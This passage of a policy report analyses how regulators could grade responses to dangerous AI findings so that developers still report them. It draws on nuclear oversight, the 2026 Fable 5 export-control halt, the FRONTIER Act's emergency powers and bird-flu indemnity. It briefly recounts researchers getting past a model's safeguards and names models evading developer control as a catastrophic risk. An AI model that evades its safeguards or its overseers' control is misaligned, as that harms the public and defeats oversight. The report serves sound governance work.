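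The NRC also makes it hard for a plant to escape attention by improving briefly. If a poor indicator returns to Green before the extra inspection, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the original color and keeps it open until inspectors are satisfied. A plant in Column 4 stays there until it has met its written commitments, and the NRC can continue some of the extra oversight for up to two years afterward. An AI authority could copy this rule, so that a developer that retrained a model until it scored just below a threshold would have to show that the danger was really gone before returning to a milder step.

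Each step also brings more inspectors, who may find problems that the owner has missed or denied. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group that has long criticized nuclear safety, describes how Arizona Public Service dismissed early signs of decline at its plant as isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. The extra oversight in Column 2 found several more such problems. The company replaced the plant's senior managers as the reactors dropped through the next two columns. This is only one case, but it suggests that a middle step can make inspectors more likely to find problems that a developer has not yet disclosed.

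Problems at nuclear plants were already likely to be detected, since each site has at least two resident inspectors. The Action Matrix is therefore a poor test of whether graduated consequences would persuade an unwatched company to report its own problems. The limited evidence available is not encouraging. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), staff reviewed 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that owners had identified only about 20 percent of the White ones. The estimate is rough because old inspection reports do not always make clear who found a problem.

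### Sorting AI incidents

No AI law has a table like the Action Matrix. The closest attempt to sort incidents systematically comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their framework decides which incidents need an international response, and it does not restrict any model, but an authority could use similar questions to choose a step. It has eight criteria:

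1. whether AI helped cause the incident
2. whether the incident falls within the framework's scope
3. whether it involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of control by the developer
4. whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents
5. what kind of harm it did, and how severe that harm was
6. whether containing it requires several countries
7. whether it did permanent damage that affects other countries
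8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness

Incidents fall into three groups. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. They classified three as discard, two as alert, and five as escalate, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

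One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding unconfirmed cases may be reasonable for an international body with limited time, but it would be a poor default for a national authority, which could require mild safeguards while someone investigates.

The third criterion is more useful for a response schedule because it applies before anyone suffers harm. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, theft of a model's weights is itself grounds for escalation. They point out that under California's SB 53, such a theft is a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer would see the theft but might never learn what the thieves did next.

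The fourth criterion addresses harms that look small one at a time. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented. Someone assessing each image separately would have rated it as moderate, but the framework grouped them and escalated the case. Grouping could also stop a developer from splitting one serious problem into several minor reports.

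The NRC has moved the other way. Since May, several White results in the same area no longer add up to Column 3. Its staff argued that White results are of low significance and that no plant had reached Column 3 by this route since 2015. Adding up small findings catches patterns, but it also makes each report more costly than the last. In the invented example, if a third minor finding led to staged access, the developer's cost of reporting it would rise from $20 million to $150 million, uncomfortably close to the reporting limit of $171 million. An authority could reduce this problem by combining only findings with a shared cause and responding to a pattern with an inspection before considering a restriction.

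Gomez and colleagues tested only ten incidents, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. Better sorting also doesn't help with incidents that developers never report.

### Limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is an example of staged access. On June 26, 2026, the company said it had shown the US government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

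The delay before approval lasted only 12 days, so it probably cost OpenAI far less than a halt would have. It also gave the government and the first users some time to look for problems while few people had access. Nobody has published evidence of what they found, so we cannot tell how much protection the delay provided.

OpenAI's cooperation is also hard to interpret, because it came two weeks after the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards that action as an implicit threat to every other developer. On this reading, OpenAI accepted a moderate restriction because it had just seen a severe one. Ayres and Braithwaite expect the severe sanctions at the top of a pyramid to have this effect, but they want regulators to escalate patiently and give plenty of warning, so that firms see the process as fair.

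The government did little to make this step predictable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The government finalized a framework for such models in August but kept it secret. Under these conditions, a developer that shares a worrying result cannot tell whether it will lose two weeks or six months of revenue. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear rules, and describes the recently introduced FRONTIER Act as an early attempt.

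Staged access would be easier to accept if the authority announced at the start who can use the model, what evidence would justify opening it to everyone, and when the restriction will end if the authority takes no action. The end date matters because a temporary restriction without one could be as burdensome as a halt.

### How a possible halt affects the first report

Suppose a report in the invented example leads first to added safeguards, which cost the developer $20 million. If they fail, the authority orders a halt, which costs another $900 million. Let x be the developer's estimate of the chance that this happens. The average cost of reporting is then 20 + 900x. The developer reports if this is no more than the reporting limit of about 171:

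20 + 900x ≤ 171, so x ≤ 151 / 900, or about 17 percent.

| Chance of a later halt | Average cost of reporting ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | Report |
| 5% | 65 | Report |
| 15% | 155 | Report |
| 20% | 200 | Hide |
| 60% | 560 | Hide |

This calculation assumes that if the authority discovers a hidden finding, it applies the same steps and adds the $400 million penalty. If the authority instead halted any model whose developer had hidden a dangerous finding, hiding would cost an average of 390, and the developer would report as long as x was below about 41 percent. If a later halt cost only 600, because the developer had earned revenue in the meantime, the 17 percent limit would rise to about 25 percent.

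A middle step helps if it makes some halts unnecessary. If safeguards fail for 30 percent of findings and the authority then goes straight to a halt, reporting costs the developer an average of 290, and the developer hides the finding. If the authority first tries staged access, at a cost of 150, and that is enough in two thirds of those cases, only 10 percent of findings end in a halt. The average cost falls to 155 (20 + 45 + 90), and the developer reports.

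These averages are misleading, however, when developers know how bad their own findings are. Of 100 findings, 80 might be moderate, each with a 5 percent chance of ending in a halt, and 20 might be grave, each with a 60 percent chance. If developers report the moderate findings and hide the grave ones, 12 of the hidden findings would have required a halt. With a 30 percent chance of detecting each one, the authority would miss about eight of those 12.

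This is still much better than halting every reported model, which would lead developers to hide all 100 findings. But it makes the halt rate misleadingly low. Only four of the 80 reports end in a halt, or 5 percent, while the rate across all findings would be 16 percent. Publicizing the lower rate would not reassure developers with grave findings, because they know their own risk of a halt is higher.

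Now suppose developers must decide whether to report before they can tell a moderate finding from a grave one. Each faces a 16 percent chance of a halt, so reporting costs an average of 20 + 144, or 164. That is just below the limit, so developers report all 100 findings. An authority is therefore more likely to hear about the worst dangers if developers report while they are still uncertain.

### Credit for reporting early

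A schedule can treat a finding more leniently if the developer reports it soon after the first warning sign. For example, it might guarantee that such a report leads to no restrictions beyond safeguards for the first 60 days, unless there is an immediate threat to life. A developer that completed months of private tests before reporting would lose this protection. The guarantee would have the most effect when the developer does not yet know what the tests will show.

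The NRC introduced its own credit in May 2026. A White finding that a plant's owner identifies no longer moves the plant out of Column 1. The owner still has to investigate the cause and make repairs, and inspectors still check the work. Staff recommended the change to encourage owners to find and fix problems before an emergency exposes them. One drawback they listed was that people might think the NRC now considered such findings less serious.

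It is too early to know whether owners have begun to identify more problems. The change also coincides with lighter inspection in some areas. For example, cybersecurity inspections now take place every three years instead of every two, according to a February 2026 NRC staff paper. If owners do report more, the lighter inspection will make it difficult to judge whether plants have become more open or the agency is missing more.

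Giving credit also requires a rule for deciding who found the problem. When the NRC's commissioners approved the change, they told staff to define an owner-identified finding clearly (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). An AI authority would need to do the same. A developer should earn credit for discovering through its own tests that an agent can escape its controls, but not for reporting a break-in that the victim has already noticed.

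The new credit covers only White findings, but an older exception also covers Yellow and Red ones. It applies when an owner voluntarily reviews a plant's original design and finds an old flaw that routine checks would probably have missed, provided the owner corrects it promptly and it does not reflect current practices. The NRC then does not count the flaw together with the plant's other results, and it responds even to a Red finding with the type of inspection that normally goes with Column 3. It still publishes the flaw's true color. The equivalent for AI would be a milder response to dangers that a developer discovers through tests beyond the required ones, while the public record still shows how serious they are.

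Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes a broader promise in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The government would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect developers that correct errors in their own filings in good faith. A truthful developer could still face a halt, because a restriction is not a penalty. ARI also suggests that when the government and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment should stop until they resolve the dispute. This would protect the public in the meantime, but it would also raise x, since any developer whose safeguards are open to dispute would have to expect at least a temporary halt.

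### Time to fix the problem

A notice-and-cure period lowers x if the developer can repair the model in time. Suppose a developer thinks safeguards have a 40 percent chance of failing. Reporting would cost it an average of 380, so it hides the finding. If it expects to repair three quarters of those failures during the cure period, the chance of a halt falls to 10 percent and the average cost of reporting falls to 110. The developer would report even if it expected to spend another 50 on repairs.

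The public bears the risk while the developer works on a fix. If the expected harm of 5,000 in the example were spread evenly over a year, it would be about 417 a month with no new protection, 208 with added safeguards, and 8 under a halt. A three-month cure period with safeguards would add about 600 to the expected harm compared with an immediate halt. That could be worth accepting if the developer would otherwise have hidden the finding, but safeguards should start on the first day and the period should be short. A danger that could kill thousands of people in a single event may be too severe to allow any cure period.

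Developers might also use the time to negotiate. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a firm can gain by delaying even when compliance would be cheap, because it postpones the expense and may win concessions. They propose making firms lose by delaying. Banking law does this with fixed deadlines, such as the 45 days a bank has to submit a plan to restore its capital. An AI authority could set a deadline for the repair and a test the model must pass, then move automatically to the next step if the model fails. It should offer this period only to developers that report their findings, because reporting would bring no advantage if a developer that hid a finding got the same time after being caught.

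### Keeping the steps small

A large jump between two steps gives a developer a reason to keep a result just below the threshold. Suppose a model that scores 70 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability goes to staged access, while one that scores 69 needs only added safeguards. That one point is worth $130 million to the developer, which could lower the score by testing less thoroughly. If many developers did this, their results would cluster in the high 60s, and the authority would have trouble telling which models belonged there.

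Officials may add to the clustering. Ayres and Braithwaite note that juries sometimes refuse to convict when they consider the punishment excessive, and that many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers who would face mandatory prison. Similarly, an official who thinks a model should be restricted, but less severely than the schedule requires, may find reasons to score it lower.

Smaller steps reduce the temptation for developers to adjust their tests. The authority could begin limiting access at a score of 60 and tighten it gradually, by reducing the number of users or lengthening the restricted period, so that each additional point cost the developer about $13 million. It could also have outside evaluators repeat the tests on any model that falls just short of a threshold. An unusual number of results in that range would suggest that developers were adjusting their tests.

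The largest jump in the example is from staged access at 150 to a halt at 900, and smaller steps help less there. An authority could add a step costing 400, such as allowing only internal use under the supervision of inspectors. This would avoid a halt for some models, but 400 is well above the reporting limit, so a developer that expected this step would hide its finding. To make reporting worthwhile, the authority would have to raise the penalty for concealment from 400 to about 933, increase the detection chance to 50 percent, or reimburse part of the developer's loss.

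## Deciding who can order a halt, on what evidence and for how long

A developer deciding whether to report a dangerous finding has to guess who might order a halt, what evidence that official would need and how long the halt would last. When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, no American law written for AI covered these points. Six weeks later, members of Congress introduced a bill that would cover some of them.

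### The 18-day halt

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI innovation and security that created a way for developers and the government to cooperate voluntarily on the deployment of frontier models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class and had let only a handful of organizations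 use one. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The US government and other outsiders helped test the safeguards.

Within three days of Fable 5's launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

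At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Transformer's article argues that officials knew a full shutdown was the only way to comply and used export controls to get a general ban.

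The government reopened access in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic worked with the government to train another classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the Commerce Department's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. The public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

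### Whether the evidence justified a halt

The Commerce Department published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders have had to piece the reasons together. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by the legal website Just Security, criticized the failure to publish them soon afterward. One of the order's legal grounds was an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that concern about Chinese access and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alarmed the administration. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. When the halt ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks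 ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

These reasons would justify ending the halt at different times. If officials feared Chinese access, they could lift the order once Anthropic controlled who used the models. If they feared the bypass, they could lift it once someone had fixed the weakness. But if they were waiting to secure the government's own systems, Anthropic could do nothing to shorten the wait.

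On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts."

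Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws. The researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could produce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but two outside experts gave similar accounts. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, described the work as defensive. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said after talking to technical staff on the various sides that the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

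Stamos also organized an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, asking the administration to reverse the order. Experts feared that developers would respond to the order by removing their models' ability to find flaws that defenders need to fix. Landowners similarly destroyed something useful when they cut down old pines to avoid woodpecker rules.

The government still had a case for acting quickly. Fable 5 was three days old, very many people could use it, and officials could not rule out that one narrow bypass would lead to a broader one. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who call the order unprecedented in other respects, accept that public reports about the models gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. A halt of a few days while government testers repeated Amazon's work would have been easy to defend. The following two weeks are harder to justify,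 since testers could have compared Fable 5 with older models in much less time.

The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, the government had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The government had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

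Some observers suspected a political motive for the order. Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict for months, and in February the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk. Just Security's analysis found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and Transformer's article found it hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the government disliked. The administration added to the suspicion by calling a security researcher whom Anthropic had brought in a "radical Democrat." However, officials lifted the order after a technical repair and also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The public evidence does not settle the matter. But even an unfounded suspicion can affect whether companies report dangerous findings, because a company on bad terms with the government will expect a harsher response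 to the same finding.

### Effects on later reporting

Amazon reported the finding, so the halt did not punish Anthropic for reporting it. Anthropic had already said publicly, when it launched Fable 5, that people would probably find some jailbreaks. The case therefore provides little direct evidence about whether halts make developers hide what they know. It may still have changed developers' expectations, because after June any developer could reasonably fear that even a modest weakness in a released model would lead to a shutdown within days. In the invented example, a developer hides a finding once it thinks the chance of a later halt is above about 17 percent.

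The disclosures that followed do not show that developers became more secretive. On June 30, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and give officials earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities. It also opened a program for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July and its doubts about Astra in August.

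None of this is strong evidence that the halt was harmless. Anthropic announced its promises on the day the government lifted the order, when it had good reason to appear cooperative. OpenAI's break-in had a victim outside the company. Any findings that developers hid because of the halt would be missing from the public record. There seems to be no published comparison of how much developers reported before and after June.

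The case may also affect outsiders who find weaknesses. A researcher who wants a company to fix a flaw but not withdraw the product might now avoid telling the government. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models but also develops its own. Nothing suggests that it acted in bad faith, but a less scrupulous competitor might exaggerate a finding to get a product halted. An authority should therefore repeat an outsider's test before relying on it for anything longer than a brief emergency order.

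### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

On July 23, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce explicit power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk."

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

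- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A risk is imminent if it is "present or impending."

The Secretary would normally go through these steps:

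| Step | What the bill requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A chance for the developer to fix the problem and to respond | None stated |
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days at most |
| Hearing | Access to the information behind the order; the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it | The developer applies within 10 days; the Secretary decides within 30 days of the application |
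| Final order | A written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons | 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding |
| Rescission | An end to all or part of the order once the developer meets its stated criteria, or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk | 14 days to answer a developer's application |

The Secretary can skip the first step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to fix the problem promptly after the order takes effect. The bill sets no minimum length for this chance, so it could be as short as an afternoon.

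A developer can also shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing. The order lapses seven days after the hearing decision, even if the Secretary wins, unless a final order has replaced it. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

Every order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the criteria for lifting them. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also explain how. Instead of a complete halt, the Secretary can restrict particular users, uses or channels, which allows staged access, or let the model run only with certain safeguards. Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and people who do so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

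The bill would also give the government more information. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is harmed. The maximum fine for failing to report would be $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which is close to the $400 million concealment penalty in the invented example. But a dangerous test result is not in itself a critical safety incident, so the government would learn of it mainly through the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers would have to send about every three months.

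The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary for a possible emergency order, according to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). This requirement makes findings harder to hide, but it also gives developers who fear a halt a reason to keep the assessor away from anything alarming. The bill tries to prevent this by guaranteeing the assessor access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

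The bill has not become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill's July 23 referral to two House committees as the latest action. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pushing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

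Until Congress acts, developers have only the voluntary framework under the June executive order, which the government finalized in August but kept secret.

### How Section 8 would have changed the June halt

Under Section 8, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 on June 12, because a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. He would first have had to offer Anthropic a chance to fix the bypass or explain in writing why there was no time. The government knew about the model before its release and learned of a specific weakness only afterward, so it might have been able to do either.

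Anthropic would have learned much more, because the order would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and state what would end the restriction. If the problem was the bypass, Anthropic could have started on the new classifier immediately. If the government was waiting to secure its own systems, it would have had to say so. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. The public might have learned little, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

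The order could also have been narrower. The June restriction depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not check. Section 8 would have let the Secretary close Fable 5 to the public while Anthropic's staff and the trusted partners kept using Mythos 5. Those partners, some of which defend critical infrastructure, waited two weeks for their exemption.

The deadlines would have made less difference. If Anthropic had applied for a hearing on Monday, June 15, the Secretary could have taken until July 15 to decide. The provisional order could then have lasted until July 22, or until July 27 if Anthropic had not asked for a hearing. If Anthropic had applied that same Monday to have the order rescinded, an answer would have been due by June 29, one day before the real halt ended.

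Anthropic and its customers might even have been worse off in court under the bill. It prevents courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issues a final one. A halt that lasted 18 days would have ended before any final order. The customer who sued in June might therefore have been unable to challenge a similar order under Section 8, however weak the evidence for it.

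The June evidence may not have met the bill's standard. The government would have had to argue that the bypass created a material risk of a cyberattack causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic would have replied that other models could do everything in Amazon's report. The bill is ambiguous about that defense. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available," which seems to favor Anthropic. But the bill separately excludes public information only when it is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a Secretary could argue that GPT-5.5's abilities are irrelevant.

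A future government might also avoid Section 8 by citing a different risk. The bill makes Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But one legal ground for the June order was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the Commerce Department could give that reason again. A court would have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real motive. If it was not, the developer would get none of Section 8's protections. A company could then have fewer rights when its model poses a moderate danger than when it poses a catastrophic one.

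### Whether limits on halts encourage reporting

The bill's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, says it will give developers "clear rules of the road" (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Clear limits could encourage reporting by lowering what a developer expects a halt to cost. Suppose the $900 million halt in the invented example lasts a year and costs the same amount each day. A shorter halt then costs proportionally less, and the developer reports if the cost is below the reporting limit of about $171 million.

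| Halt the developer expects | Cost ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, as in June 2026 | 44 | Report |
| 45 days, a full provisional order | 111 | Report |
| 135 days, a provisional order and one final order | 333 | Hide |
| One year | 900 | Hide |

The developer would accept a halt of up to about 70 days. If it expects a full provisional order, followed by one final order with probability y, its average cost is 111 + 222y, and it reports as long as y is below about 27 percent. A 45-day limit could therefore make a real difference to a developer that expects to repair its model in that time.

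This estimate is probably too optimistic. Customers who lose access to a model may switch to a competitor in the first week and never return, so the early days of a halt could cost the developer much more than later ones. If the first 45 days cost twice as much as the table assumes, the developer would hide the finding even if it were certain that no final order would follow. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, so halting one model could delay its successors.

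The time limits reassure developers least when the findings are most dangerous. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times by making a new finding each time. Allowing renewals is sensible, because a model that could help someone cause a pandemic does not become safe after 135 days. But a developer that knows it cannot fix such a model will expect repeated renewals despite the 90-day limit. Section 8 also treats a developer that reports a danger no better than one that hides it, although the bill's fines apply only to the second. The Secretary could improve on this by promising developers that report early a chance to fix the problem before any order, and by using the emergency exception more readily when a developer has concealed the danger.

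#### The objection that the government would be too slow

Some people want the government to have broader powers. A separate House bill, introduced the same week as the FRONTIER Act, would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). One reason to prefer a broad power is that hearings and written findings take time, and a model can do damage in hours.

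Section 8 largely avoids this problem by putting most of the procedure after the order. In an emergency, the Secretary would need only a preliminary determination and a written explanation of why there was no time for notice, both of which officials could prepare in a day.

Delay is more likely before the Secretary learns of a danger. Section 8 includes no power to inspect developers or test their models. The government can order an extra assessment of the very largest developers at any time, but for smaller ones it would rely heavily on their own reports and on tips from outsiders. The law could help by letting government testers examine any frontier model when they have a specific concern.

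The 45-day limit may also be too short for some dangers. Testers can repeat a software attack in days, but testing whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon can require a long laboratory trial. If the Secretary could not complete a finding in 45 days, the model would return to use, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order without new facts. A longer limit for biological dangers would reduce this risk but make developers less willing to report them. A better solution might be to let the model return only with strict safeguards while testing continues.

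#### The objection that the threshold is too high

Some serious harms would fall below the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. A model that helped thousands of criminals commit separate small frauds might never meet them, because the bill counts only harm from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would have had to argue that a model capable of it posed a material risk of much greater harm.

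However, the bill requires only a risk of harm on this scale and does not say how likely the harm must be. The word "imminent" limits the definition less than it seems to, because only the risk must be present or impending, and a model with a dangerous ability arguably presents a risk for as long as it exists. The Secretary could therefore apply the definition to many powerful models, or wait to apply it until an attack was under way. A developer with an ambiguous finding would still have to guess what the Secretary would do, and rules are partly meant to remove that uncertainty.

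Lowering the casualty figure would allow the government to halt more models without making its decisions easier to predict. Defining how likely the harm must be and which tests can show it would be more useful. For dangers below the threshold, the law could let the government require added safeguards or staged access, with similar rights to notice and a hearing for developers. Officials would then have less reason to stretch the definition of catastrophe or turn to export controls.

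### Criteria for starting and ending a halt

The evidence needed for a halt should depend on how much harm the model could do. In the invented example, a dangerous model with added safeguards causes expected harm of about $208 million a month, and a halt cuts this to $8 million. Spread over a year, the halt costs the developer $75 million a month. If the danger is real, a halt averts $200 million more harm a month than safeguards do, so it is worth doing if the chance of real danger exceeds about 38 percent. If the expected harm were ten times as large, a chance of about 4 percent would be enough.

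These figures leave out what legitimate users lose and the reports that developers might withhold if officials are quick to order halts. Both are reasons to require more evidence. Even allowing for these, officials should want fairly strong evidence before halting a model over a moderate weakness, and much less before halting one that could cause mass deaths. But a low standard of evidence gives developers more reason to avoid testing for the worst dangers. Officials can limit this effect by keeping the first halt short and requiring stronger evidence to extend it, so that a developer loses weeks instead of months to a false alarm.

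For jailbreaks, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are drafting a common way to judge the evidence. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

1. how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools
2. how many different harmful tasks it works for
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
4. how easily other people could find it

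The Amazon report would probably have scored low on the first, since older models could do the same work. With an agreed scale like this, the government and Anthropic could have argued about something more specific than whether the bypass was serious.

The scale would bind the same companies that are drafting it, so an authority should examine it before adopting it. The first criterion is the most questionable, because it compares each model with those already available. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none will score high, even as the total danger grows. An authority could avoid this by also comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as what a skilled person could do without AI.

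Officials should run these comparisons themselves before extending a halt beyond the first few days, and include other companies' models. If a rival's model has the same weakness, the authority should restrict both or neither. Equal treatment would be fairer and would make a halt less costly for each developer. In June, this rule would have forced the government to explain how Fable 5 differed from rival models or admit that it didn't.

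The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the finding. A Secretary who never published methods would not have to prepare an assessment. Congress could close this gap by requiring the Secretary to publish methods within a fixed time, and by having CAISI or a similar body carry out the assessment.

The bill gives the final decision to the Secretary, a political appointee who must consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice. A single official can act quickly and answers to the President and Congress, but a developer may fear being judged more on its politics than on its test results. Congress could let the Secretary issue a provisional order alone but require the technical body to confirm the danger before a final order. The Secretary could still decline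 to halt a model despite a worrying assessment, for instance because hospitals depend on it. The technical body would need some independence for this to reassure anyone, since a Secretary who could dismiss its head could pressure it to change its findings.

The criteria for ending a halt should be just as specific. An order could name the test that the model must pass, the people who will run it and the number of days they have. The June halt ended when a new classifier blocked one reported technique in over 99 percent of attempts, but nobody had publicly set that target in advance. For a serious danger, testers should also try new methods, since attackers can look for variations on the original technique.

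Restoring access in stages would shorten the most costly part of a halt. Vetted defenders could return first, as they did in June, followed by the public once the model had passed its tests. If no repair can make a model safe, its developer will expect to lose everything it would have earned from that model. Better procedures cannot reduce that loss, but the government could compensate the developer for part of it.

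## Compensating a developer that is halted

When an American poultry farmer reports bird flu, the government has the whole flock killed to stop the virus from spreading, then pays the farmer for the birds. This is the most complete precedent for compensating a developer that reports a dangerous finding and has to stop using its model. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal to do the same for AI, so an authority that wanted to try it would have to design most of the scheme itself.

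### What the government pays poultry farmers

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), an agency of the US Department of Agriculture, makes the payments, which are called indemnity. APHIS's *HPAI Response Poultry Indemnity Valuation* (2023) states that they are meant to encourage prompt reporting and private investment in biosecurity. HPAI is highly pathogenic avian influenza, the deadly form of bird flu. Biosecurity means keeping disease off a farm, for instance by disinfecting equipment and keeping wild birds away from feed. APHIS values each bird at the market price of a healthy one. It also covers the cost of killing the birds, disposing of them and cleaning the barns.

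Farmers still lose money because the law does not let APHIS pay for income lost while a farm is out of production, according to the agency's 2016 factsheet *The HPAI Indemnity and Compensation Process*. An egg farm can lose months of income because new hens do not start laying until they are about 20 weeks old (Congressional Research Service, *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present*, 2025).

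APHIS pays only for birds that are still alive when officials inventory the flock, and the current strain of bird flu kills nearly every bird it infects. A farmer who waits a few days can therefore claim for fewer birds, which is why the agency tells farmers to report sick birds immediately. An AI authority could create similar pressure by reducing the payment for each week that passes between the first warning sign and the report. It could also refuse to pay once a victim or an outside researcher has revealed the danger.

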